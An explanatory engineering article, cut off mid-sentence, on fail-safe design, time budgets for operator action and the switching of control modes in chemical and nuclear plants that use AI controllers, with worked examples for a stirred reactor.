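# Fail-safe design and human override in AI-controlled plants

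## How a plant is controlled and where AI and the operator fit in

Fail-safe design means building a plant so that a failure moves it towards its safe state, in which the hazard is absent or controlled and which the plant can hold for as long as needed. Human override means that an operator, on their own initiative, replaces or blocks an automatic action. Engineers in chemical works, refineries and power stations relied on both long before AI controllers existed. An AI controller is a learned model that chooses or recommends control actions, and it may be anything from a small neural network to a large reasoning model. Some of these plants now use one, and the operator normally keeps the authority to overrule it. How useful that authority is depends heavily on the rest of the plant's controls, which are arranged in layers.

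### One reactor, from the valves up

A stirred tank in which two liquids react and give off heat (an exothermic reaction) can be cooled by water running through a jacket around it. The heat released by the reaction rises steeply with temperature, but the heat removed by the jacket rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the water. If the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket removes it, the tank warms, the reaction speeds up, and the temperature runs away until the reactants are used up or the vessel bursts.

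The margin can be narrow. In a simple model, the reaction rate is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature, and the tank holds plenty of unreacted liquid. The jacket removes heat at the rate UA(T − Tc), where Tc is the water temperature and UA measures how well the wall conducts heat. At balance, this equals Q, the rate at which the reaction releases heat. A small rise in temperature dies away only if removal grows faster than release, which requires UA > Q·E/RT². Substituting UA(T − Tc) for Q gives T − Tc < RT²/E. For an illustrative tank at 80 °C with an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, the right-hand side is about 13 °C. If the water must be more than 13 °C colder than the tank to maintain the balance, the tank is unstable unless something keeps adjusting the cooling.

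Several layers of equipment and one layer of people share that work. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary by plant.

| Layer | Task at the reactor | Typical time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Measure temperature, pressure, flow and level; admit feed and cooling water | Under a second to a minute |
| Regulatory control | Holds each measurement at its setpoint | Recalculates about once a second |
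| Supervisory optimisation | Moves the setpoints | Minutes to hours |
| Alarms and operator | Diagnose and intervene | Minutes |
| Protection system | Shuts the reactor down at a limit | Seconds |
| Relief devices | Vent the tank when pressure gets too high | Fractions of a second |

Regulatory control consists of conventional feedback loops. The usual algorithm, PID, sets the valve using the sum of three terms: one proportional to the gap between setpoint and measurement, one to the gap's accumulated total and one to its rate of change. These loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the network of industrial computers that also drives the operator's screens. A loop corrects only what its sensor measures, so a temperature probe stuck at a low reading will make the loop reduce the cooling on a tank that is too hot.

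Supervisory software, often called advanced process control or APC, uses a model of the process to choose the setpoints. It might raise the feed rate until the cooling valve is nearly fully open, since the reactor makes the most product there. An AI controller fits fairly naturally at this level because a bad setpoint still has to pass through the regulatory loops, and alarms still sound if the temperature goes out of range.

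The operator can change a setpoint, put a loop in manual and move the valve directly, or shut the reactor down. Operators also know things that no loop measures, such as that a fitter is working on the cooling pump this morning. But they are slow, and a single fault can set off many alarms at once. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from Norway's Halden human-factors programme, Bye (2026) notes that alarm floods have been a problem in the process industries for decades and that operators often read alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant.

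If all of this fails, a separate, simple protection system shuts the plant down when a limit is reached, without needing anyone's approval. Process engineers call it a safety instrumented system, and nuclear engineers call it a reactor protection system. At our tank, it closes the feed and fully opens the cooling. This automatic shutdown is called a trip, and a trip that happens without a real hazard is called a spurious trip. Liquid already in the tank keeps reacting after the feed stops, so the last layer is a disc that bursts or a spring-loaded valve that opens under the pressure of the contents alone, without electricity or software. Designers size these devices for particular accidents, and a faster runaway than they assumed can still rupture the vessel.

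### Why the protection system stands apart

A failure of the ordinary controls is one of the main events a protection system is there to handle, so the two must not fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls fail dangerously once in ten years and that the protection system's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed) is one in a hundred. If the two are independent, the reactor overheats unchecked once in a thousand years. Now suppose one control failure in ten comes from a temperature probe that both systems share. The protection system misses those failures, and the reactor overheats unchecked about once in ninety years. Engineers use the term dependence for the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. Dependence also applies to people, since a wrong AI diagnosis can make the operator more likely to miss the fault.

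A second, more practical reason for the separation is that engineers retune and extend the ordinary controls all the time, while a protection system can stay small enough to test thoroughly and remain unchanged for years. The separation is more valuable when the controller is an AI that its owner retrains. Bye observes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment in the safety loop, and judges that the loop does not seem ready for AI. He leaves open the possibility of using AI elsewhere in the plant while the safety claim rests on the traditional systems.

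The simplest fail-safe arrangement is de-energise-to-trip. A spring pushes the feed valve shut. Compressed air holds the valve open against the spring, and a small electrically powered pilot valve keeps the air in. To trip the reactor, the protection system cuts the current to the pilot valve, which vents the air and lets the spring close the feed valve. A blown fuse, a severed cable or a failed air compressor has the same effect, so the most common faults lead to the safe state. On the cooling valve, the spring pushes the valve open instead. Many nuclear reactors use the same principle. Electromagnetic latches hold up the control rods, and when the current stops, the rods fall into the core under gravity, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

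The arrangement has limits. A valve jammed open with dirt stays open with or without current. Some safety equipment, such as a pump that injects a chemical to stop the reaction, needs power to work. A loose wire also causes a spurious trip. The principle helps only a little with an AI controller. Simple equipment can detect when a crashed computer stops sending signals, but it can't distinguish a wrong setpoint from a right one, because both arrive as normal electrical signals.

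### Advice and control in 2026

An advisory AI displays information for a person to act on, while a controlling AI adjusts a setpoint or valve itself. The distinction matters, but it is not sharp. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and he includes the operators. Under this definition, an AI that tells a control-room operator what has gone wrong is inside the loop, even though it controls no equipment. A tool that searches old incident reports for engineers is outside the loop unless someone connects it to the control room.

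Most AI in American nuclear plants is of this last sort. According to ITHome's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an IEEE Spectrum report from October 2026, nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to use AI in their operations this year, and most took it. The main product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), works on documents. Atomic Canyon (2026), the Californian company that developed it with three industry bodies, made it available across the fleet in August after a six-month pilot. One assistant answers plain-language questions and cites its source records; another finds past operating events by meaning as well as by keyword. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, the material searched includes regulatory guides and technical reports, and the retrieval models were trained on more than 53 million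 pages from the US nuclear regulator.

The saving is in staff time. At Diablo Canyon in California, which installed an earlier Atomic Canyon product, a manager told The Markup that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures (*For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*, 2025). Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said in the same article that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that time. His view had changed little by October 2026, when ITHome reported that he expected people to stay involved in plant operation for a very long time.

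The tools are nevertheless moving closer to use in the control room. NIVA's third assistant, still in development, is for troubleshooting, and EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, describes it as AI-assisted problem diagnosis. Nuclearn (2026), a rival supplier, plans decision support for operators that draws on plant simulators. Some reactors already use AI to predict conditions in the core. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* describes software, developed with two US operators, that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor's fuel will come to its thermal limits. Each of these tools gives advice, but a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a wrong search result. Bye says that AI engineers may talk about being right 94 per cent of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

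So far, AI has directly controlled reactors only in university laboratories. PUR-1, at Purdue University in Indiana, produces at most about 10 kilowatts of heat. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho Falls in July. Computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to Indiana, where nobody moved a rod by hand.

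AI played a smaller part in this than the headlines suggested. The team first ran the reactor under an automatic digital controller, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The model was meant to smooth out small power fluctuations, and the reactor's own safety systems could still override it. The laboratory's announcement gives no figures for how long the model ran or how it compared with the conventional controller. The test therefore shows that such a model can be connected to the reactor's controls, but provides little evidence about the quality of its decisions. Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, also leads a related project there that aims to validate "semi-autonomous" control (Chatzidakis, 2026), which seems a fairer description.

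### Learned controllers in chemical and gas plants

ENEOS Materials has let AI control valves directly at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column whose liquid level neither PID nor APC could hold satisfactorily. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports on a 2026 talk by an ENEOS manager. The automation firm Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the column. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and entered the ones they accepted. The controller then began setting the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active.

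In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, when Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to hold the level. The ENEOS manager says it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems. These accounts come from the supplier and its customer, and nobody independent appears to have checked them. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article. Even so, four years of routine production suggests that this is more than a demonstration.

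The 35-day run is weaker evidence about override. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators telephoned during the run to ask whether they might stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have stopped it themselves but called a colleague first. Since the run had no takeovers, it cannot show whether a takeover would have come in time. For this column, returning to conventional operation means going back to the manual valve work that the AI replaced, so the backup depends on a skill that operators now have fewer chances to practise.

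A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers run the core of the plant's unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acid gases from natural gas. The initial results were 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity use, and significantly less manual intervention by operators. Yokogawa was still evaluating the installation in detail when it published these results.

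### The problem for the designer

Suppose the temperature reading in the stirred tank rises four degrees in two minutes. The AI controller attributes the rise to a drifting probe and recommends leaving the feed on. The operator suspects that the cooling pump is failing. Either may be right. If the probe is at fault and the operator overrides the AI and stops the feed, the plant loses a batch unnecessarily. If the pump is failing and the operator leaves the feed on, unreacted liquid keeps flowing into a tank that is losing its cooling.

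The protection system can still miss a hazard, because it acts only on the limits that someone thought to set. An AI controller that runs the tank slightly too cold, perhaps to save energy, slows the reaction and lets unreacted feed build up while every reading stays within its limits. When the tank later warms, the trip closes the feed valve, but a dangerous amount of unreacted feed is already in the tank.

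Telling the operator to be sceptical is not enough either. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, and an operator who has watched a controller behave well for four years has some reason to trust it. Overruling a controller that is right can be just as dangerous as trusting one that is wrong. The automation could instead start a handover, passing the decision to the operator, but that helps only if enough of the time budget remains. The time budget is the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. Checking the probe against a second instrument and sending someone to look at the pump both use up some of that interval, and the feed valve has to be either open or shut in the meantime.

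## Setting the safe state, the time available and who does what

Designers can settle most of the response to an upset beforehand, so that no one has to decide during it whether the feed valve should be open or shut. They name a safe state for each hazard, work out how much time there is to reach it, and only then divide the work among operators, AI and simple automatic equipment. If they divide the work first, they may give an operator a task that takes fifteen minutes when only ten are available.

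### When stopping is not enough

For the stirred tank, the obvious safe state is "feed shut", but that leaves unreacted liquid inside. If all of it reacted without any cooling, the temperature would rise by

ΔT = xq/c

where x is the unreacted share of the contents by mass, q is the heat that each kilogram of it releases, and c is the specific heat of the contents. Take illustrative values of 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram for q and 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree for c. With a tenth of the contents unreacted, the rise is 100 °C, which takes a tank at 80 °C to 180 °C. If the vessel can stand 150 °C, shutting the feed is enough only while x stays below 7 per cent.

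Above 7 per cent, the safe state has to include working equipment, such as an emergency water supply that does not depend on the normal cooling pump, or a system that injects a chemical to stop the reaction. The stirrer also has to keep turning, because the two liquids may settle into layers in a still tank, and these can then react very fast when someone restarts the stirrer.

A nuclear reactor has a more stubborn version of the problem, since nothing can stop radioactive decay. When the control rods fall, the chain reaction ends, but the fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat. A textbook approximation by Way and Wigner puts the remaining power at

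P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown in seconds, and T is the time the reactor ran beforehand, also in seconds. After a year's running, about 1 per cent of full power remains an hour after the trip, and about 0.4 per cent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 per cent is enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and three cores melted.

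The operators of a stopped reactor may therefore still have a deadline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* describes older pressurised-water reactors whose emergency pumps first drew water from a storage tank after a pipe break. Operators had to manually switch the pumps to recirculating water before the tank ran dry, and the size of the break determined how much time they had.

Shutting down and starting up carry their own risks, because temperatures, flows and levels pass through ranges in which the plant rarely operates. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened during a start-up, after operators had overfilled a distillation tower. A spurious trip can therefore lose a batch and also add risk, because operators must start the plant up again.

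Some plants also supply things that people elsewhere depend on, so shutting them down can cause harm beyond the plant. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, describes a project in which a loss of steam could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns across a refinery. On 9 August 2019, two large British generators lost output almost simultaneously after a lightning strike, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to keep the rest of the grid running. A boiler house that heats a hospital poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. For some faults, its designer may choose reduced output as the safe state, or keep the boiler running until a standby unit has started. The designer may then reserve a full stop for faults that threaten the boiler itself.

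Switching off an AI controller does not make the plant safe either, because regulatory control keeps the last setpoints, which may themselves be the problem.

### Twelve minutes and three hours

The response to a fault has five stages: detection, diagnosis, decision, action and plant response. The table shows these stages for two invented cases, with times in minutes from the first abnormal reading.

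| Stage | Runaway reaction | Composition drift |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 30 |
| Diagnosis | 4 | 45 |
| Decision | 1 | 10 |
| Action | 2 | 5 |
| Plant response | 3 | 45 |
| **Total used** | **11** | **135** |
| Time to the limit | 12 | 180 |
| Margin | 1 | 45 |

In the runaway, a tenth of the tank's contents is unreacted when the cooling pump starts to fail. Twelve minutes later the reaction will give off more heat than even full cooling can remove. The tank takes three minutes to respond once the feed is shut and the emergency water is open, so the operator has nine minutes to finish both. The operator notices the alarm after one minute, then spends four comparing the temperature probe with a second one and checking the water flow. Deciding takes one minute, and shutting the feed and opening the emergency water takes two, for a total of eight.

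A one-minute margin is too small. If the AI's suggestion that a probe is drifting adds two minutes to the diagnosis, the response comes a minute too late. Stage times also differ between crews and from one night to the next. If the total time follows a bell curve with a mean of 11 minutes and a standard deviation of two minutes, the response comes too late about three times in ten.

Engineers who design trips do a similar calculation, starting from the process safety time, which runs from the fault to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. According to PTQ, this equals the time to the trip plus the time then available for the protection system to respond. A trip at minute 6 of the runaway would leave six minutes for the valves to move and the tank to respond, roughly twice what they need. The trip would also come two minutes before the operator had finished. The operator may sometimes finish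 before the trip, but the design can't rely on that.

The composition drift happens in the same tank with a slower feed, so normally only 4 per cent of the contents is unreacted. The AI controller has begun to run the tank slightly too cold, and the unreacted share is rising by one percentage point an hour. In three hours it will pass 7 per cent, and shutting the feed will no longer be enough. No reading reaches its alarm limit, but a heat balance reveals the drift because the tank is releasing less heat than the incoming feed should produce. The operator has time to send a sample to the laboratory, ask a colleague and change the setpoints gently. The operator can usefully act until minute 135 and has finished by minute 90.

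All this assumes that somebody calculates the heat balance. If the plant relies on one laboratory sample per eight-hour shift, the unreacted share may pass the limit before any usable sign appears, and the time budget is then zero. An AI controller can help by spotting a small mismatch among dozens of readings, but it can also hide the problem. For example, if dirt builds up in the cooling jacket, the controller might compensate by opening the water valve a little further each day. The temperature then stays at its setpoint and no alarm sounds until the valve is fully open, when most of the warning time has gone.

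### Time rules for operator action

Nuclear designers generally assume that operators will take no useful action in the first 30 minutes after a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies this as a design rule. If a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help. For slower faults, the designer may rely on an operator but has to show that the operator has enough time to act.

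Timing starts when the plant indicates to the operator that a safety system needs to act. Detection, diagnosis and planning follow. The designer may count on manual action only once 30 minutes have passed and planning is complete. The operator must then finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still work in time. The runaway clearly fails to meet this deadline. Suppose the indication comes at minute 30 of the drift. Diagnosis and decision take 55 minutes, which is longer than the 30-minute minimum, so the designer counts on action from minute 85. The operator finishes at minute 90, 45 minutes before the deadline.

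ONR uses the half hour to make designers provide big enough automatic systems, on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when there are many alarms and they understand little of what is happening. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Regulators also differ on when to start counting: the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the initiating event, which makes a large difference if a fault stays hidden for twenty minutes. International guidance suggests 60 minutes for work out in the plant, but ONR warns that even this may be too short for diagnosis, communication, travel and the task itself.

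The rule still allows operators to act during the half hour. They should be able to start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but not switch off a system that is responding correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. An operator may therefore overrule the AI controller at any time, and may trip the plant by hand, but may not cancel a genuine trip.

ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, it may credit a crane driver with acting in well under 30 minutes if the driver is already at the controls, sees an unmistakable fault and only has to stop the crane. An operator weighing an AI's diagnosis against a suspicion about a pump has a much harder task, because neither the fault nor the right response is obvious.

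American practice is more finely graded. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 began in its 1984 edition with simple timing rules for choosing between operators and automatic protection early in a design, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the values from the 1994 edition in minutes, where n is the number of separate manipulations.

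| Expected frequency per reactor-year | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Rarer events get more time because crews have less practice at recognising them. The figures are based on simulator measurements from the early 1980s. Lee and colleagues report that they represent times at the 95 per cent level, so one response in twenty would be slower.

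The nuclear standard doesn't apply to a chemical tank, but its calculation is a useful illustration. If the cooling fails once in ten years and the operator has two valves to move, the allowance is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 minutes after the alarm. The alarm comes at minute 1 and the tank takes three minutes to respond, so the total is 12 minutes, exactly the limit. If the failure is rarer than that, the allowance rises to 15 minutes and the total to 19, which is past the limit.

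Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean reactor designer, think the flat 30 minutes is too cautious. Their example is a break in the pipe that draws off reactor coolant for cleaning. Korean plants assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes, while the American design on which those plants were based was allowed to assume action after 10. Longer assumed delays make the calculated accident worse, so a designer has an interest in shorter ones. Lee and colleagues say that the standard's times would have to be verified for the Korean plants before anyone used them.

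Neither rule predicts what a given crew will do. ANS explained in an earlier edition that its intervals were minimum values for plant design and not meant for setting action times in procedures or training. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times of manual actions. That seems the right emphasis for a control room with a new AI display, since old simulator times came from crews without one.

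Engineers at chemical plants, which have no half-hour convention, estimate how much protection an operator's response to an alarm provides. In layer of protection analysis, they multiply the frequency of a fault by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. The tank's illustrative figures give one unchecked runaway in a thousand years before counting the operator. Adding an operator who fails to respond one time in ten would reduce that to one in ten thousand years.

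Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets conditions for claiming the extra factor of ten. In its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the claim covers the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator response and the valve or pump that carries out the response. The alarm needs more documentation, training, testing and maintenance than an ordinary one. If the claimed risk reduction is more than a factor of ten, the whole chain, including the operator, becomes a safety instrumented system and must meet a stricter standard. Separate HSE guidance gives one failure in ten demands as typical for operator action and one in a hundred as the best anyone should claim, provided that the alarm equipment is equally reliable.

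Making the operator an independent safeguard is harder than it sounds. HSL (2016), the executive's laboratory, lists three arrangements that break independence: the operator works a valve that belongs to another safeguard, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. Our tank could easily have all three, because the operator shuts the feed valve that the protection system would also shut, and does so during an alarm flood, after an alarm from the probe that misled the AI. Similarly, an operator who gets the diagnosis from the AI controller is not an independent check on that controller. In the runaway, the operator has only one minute to act, so a careful analyst would give the operator's response no credit as a safeguard, whether or not it was independent.

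### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the step in which designers assign tasks to people, machines or both. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* starts this step by asking whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether engineers can achieve it. For the emergency shutdown in the runaway, both answers are yes, and a temperature switch and two valves are enough without AI. For the drift, full automation is neither mandatory nor clearly achievable, so designers need to divide the work between people and machines.

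The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Paul Fitts and colleagues (1951) listed what each does better. People were better at noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

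What the list says about machines mostly still holds, but some of the strengths it assigns to people are no longer theirs alone. Learned models now perceive patterns and recall facts, often better than people do. A deeper weakness is that the list compares people and machines one task at a time. In the drift, a machine may well be better at estimating the unreacted share, and a person better at judging whether to believe the estimate. But a person who did not make the estimate has less information for judging it.

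In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the two columns with a ten-level scale. In its familiar later wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, suggests one course of action at level 4, and carries out its suggestion if the person approves at level 5. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At higher levels the computer acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person entirely.

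For fail-safe design, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator doesn't respond, because they are busy or have misunderstood the message, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6. Which level is better depends on the safe state. If the plant is safe with the feed shut, a recommendation to shut it can reasonably go ahead unless someone objects, but one to reopen it should wait until someone agrees.

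A single number for the level of automation can hide differences between the stages of a task. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let the level of automation differ at each stage. They were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than high-risk decisions, but accepted automatic decisions where a person has no time to respond. On this model, an "advisory" AI can be highly automated in its analysis without operating any valves.

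The most recent scheme aimed at AI in nuclear plants is simpler. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, has four levels. At the information level, the AI supplies facts or insight and the operator interprets them. At the advice level, it suggests actions that an operator must actively accept. Under limited control, it makes simple decisions without prior approval, such as moving one valve or changing a setting up to a fixed limit, and an operator can veto them. Under full autonomy, it plans sequences of actions across several connected systems with little oversight. The butadiene controller at Yokkaichi spent its six-month trial at the advice level and then moved to something close to limited control.

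Adelard draws a real distinction between information and advice, even though neither controls the plant directly, because an operator can usually check a fact against another instrument, while the reasons behind a recommendation are much harder to check. Limited control is in one respect easier to analyse than advice, because an engineer can list the ways a single valve setting can be wrong. For full autonomy, nobody is likely to be able to list every possible sequence of actions, let alone say which are safe, so a monitor could react only once the plant was in an unsafe condition. Adelard expects fully autonomous systems to be confined to uses where every possible behaviour is harmless, and recommends working out how to assure the lower levels first.

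The two cases come out quite differently.

| Stage | Runaway reaction, 12 minutes | Composition drift, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Separate temperature probes for control and protection | AI gathers flows, temperatures and analyser readings; operator orders a sample |
| Analysing it | AI may list likely causes, but no safety action waits for them | AI estimates the unreacted share; operator compares it with the sample |
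| Choosing an action | A fixed trip limit | Operator, with the AI's recommendation |
| Carrying it out | Protection system; operator may act sooner | Operator changes setpoints, or AI trims one within a narrow range |
| Adelard level for the AI | Information | Advice, or limited control of one setpoint |

The laboratory sample is the most important entry in the drift column because it gives the operator evidence that did not come through the AI. The three hours allow time to get it.

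### People as the fallback

The usual answer to unforeseen events is to leave them to people. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for this approach in infrastructure generally. An AI trained on past data handles ordinary variation well but may behave unpredictably when a failure spreads in a way not found in that data. People can use context, improvise and weigh unwritten aims. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to machines, require human approval for decisions with severe consequences, and put people in command during a crisis.

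The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its description of AI fits a small network trained on one column better than a large reasoning model, which may suggest a sensible cause for a fault it has never encountered. But a sensible suggestion can still be wrong, and nobody has tested the model on a fault that nobody foresaw.

But the same events are hard on people. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves note that stress narrows attention and increases misjudgements. ONR points out that operators know the worst accidents only from exercises and simulators with limited models, and advises considerable caution about any claim that they will act early. Automation also removes the routine practice a person would need to take over, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983. Some events are also too fast for people to handle. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and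 colleagues, 2025) cites an incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010 in which reactor power climbed within about 40 seconds after an incomplete change from automatic to manual control.

Many designs make the operator the fallback, perhaps because nothing else is available. Adelard observes that engineers tend to use AI for tasks that conventional software can't do, so a conventional backup is unlikely to exist. The lack of an alternative doesn't mean that the operator will manage, and the time budget may already show that they won't.

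The disagreement shrinks when faults are sorted by how fast they develop and whether engineers foresaw them. A simple trip should handle fast faults that engineers foresaw. People should handle slow, puzzling faults, with whatever help an AI can give. If a fault is both fast and unforeseen, neither the operator nor the AI is dependable, and it is better to change the plant. ONR takes a similar position when a safety case cannot support its claims about what operators can do. It says the owner should modify the facility or the way it runs until those claims are either supportable or unnecessary.

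Suppose the owner of the stirred tank feeds it slowly enough to keep the unreacted share at 4 per cent instead of 10. If the cooling fails and the trip shuts the feed, the unreacted liquid can heat the tank only to about 120 °C, which the vessel can withstand, and nobody has to find the cause in four minutes. The main remaining problem is the three-hour drift, which an operator can handle. But if the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted liquid, the feed has to fall to about two-fifths of its former rate, so the owner must either accept less than half the output or build a larger tank.

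## Switching between automatic and manual control

To handle the three-hour drift, the operator may have to take over the temperature setpoint from the AI controller, run the tank by hand for a while, and then return control. A badly designed switch can move a valve suddenly or leave the operator unsure which controller is acting. Designers avoid this by defining the control modes as a state machine, which allows exactly one mode at a time and lists the permitted switches between modes. The control system blocks all other switches.

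### Six modes and the switches between them

Six modes are enough for the stirred tank.

| Mode | Who or what chooses the setpoints | Who or what moves the valves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nobody; the loops are off | Operator |
| Conventional automatic | Operator | Regulatory control |
| AI advisory | Operator, who sees the AI's recommendations | Regulatory control |
| AI supervisory | AI controller, within fixed limits | Regulatory control |
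| AI suspended | Presets that engineers chose beforehand | Regulatory control |
| Tripped | Nobody | Protection system |

In AI suspended mode, the AI controller stays disconnected until someone has resolved the cause of the suspension. The loops shouldn't keep the AI's last setpoints, but going straight back to the usual 80 °C could be worse. If unreacted feed has built up in a cold tank, warming the tank quickly would make it all react at once. A better preset for this tank cuts the feed to a low rate and holds the current temperature while the operator checks the heat balance.

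Each of the six modes could switch to any of the other five, giving 30 possible switches. The next table shows which 19 are permitted. In the table, a monitor is a component that checks the AI controller and intervenes when a value crosses a limit. The operating envelope there is the range of plant conditions in which the AI controller may act.

| Switch | Who may start it | What must be true first | What the display shows | If it fails halfway |
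|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other mode to tripped | Anyone, or the protection system | Nothing | Cause of the trip; actual valve positions | Trip stays on; operator uses a second valve |
| Either AI mode to AI suspended | Operator or a monitor | Nothing | Cause; setpoints now in force | AI stays disconnected; operator goes to manual |
| Any running mode to manual | Operator | Nothing | Actual valve positions | Valves hold still; operator trips the plant if they don't respond |
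| AI supervisory to AI advisory, or either to conventional automatic | Operator | Nothing | Setpoints now in force | AI suspended |
| Manual to conventional automatic | Operator | Two temperature probes agree; operator confirms the setpoint | Setpoint; which way the valve will move | Stays in manual |
| AI suspended to conventional automatic | Operator | Operator has recorded the cause | Presets beside the proposed setpoints | Stays suspended |
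| Conventional automatic to AI advisory | Operator | AI passes its checks; plant is inside the operating envelope | AI's recommendation beside the current setpoint | Stays in conventional automatic |
| AI advisory to AI supervisory | Operator, with the shift supervisor's agreement | As above; AI's first setpoint equals the current one | Which setpoints the AI may move, and how far | AI suspended |
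| Tripped to manual | Operator, with the shift supervisor's agreement | Operator has found the cause; readings are within limits | Actual valve positions | Stays tripped |

Nobody needs permission to reduce the AI's role or to trip the plant. After a trip, the operator must go through manual, conventional automatic and AI advisory modes, in that order, before returning to AI supervisory mode. This gives three chances to notice that something is still wrong.

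After a trip, the tank's feed valve should stay shut, even once the trip is reset, until the operator gives a separate command to open it. If the valve reopens by itself when the operator clears the trip signal, the operator may restart the reaction without meaning to. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told reactor owners to check their circuit drawings to see what safety equipment would do on a reset.

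A switch between automatic and manual control is incomplete if both controllers, or neither, send commands to the same setpoint. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, the 40-second rise in power followed an incomplete switch from automatic to manual. One remedy is a selector relay that can connect only one source of setpoints at a time. An electrical signal holds the relay in the AI position, and a spring returns it to the presets when the signal stops. The mode display should show the position of the relay's contacts, because a command sent to the relay may never have arrived.

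Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It asks owners of industrial plants to provide a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when that happens. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

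Operators can switch away from the AI only if there is another way to control the plant. At a plant like the Yokkaichi butadiene column, where the only alternative is operating the valves by hand, the owner should make sure that someone on each shift is free to do this and still knows how.

### Bumpless transfer

Returning a loop to automatic can make a valve jump. Take a proportional-integral controller, which is PID without the rate-of-change term. For the tank's cooling valve, its output is

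u = K·e + I

where u is the valve opening in per cent, e is how many degrees the tank is above its setpoint, K is the gain, and I is the integral term. In automatic, I grows at the rate K·e/Ti, where Ti is a constant called the integral time. This term gradually finds whatever valve opening the tank needs.

In manual, the operator chooses u and the controller's stored value of I goes out of date. If nothing corrects it, the valve jumps on the return to automatic by

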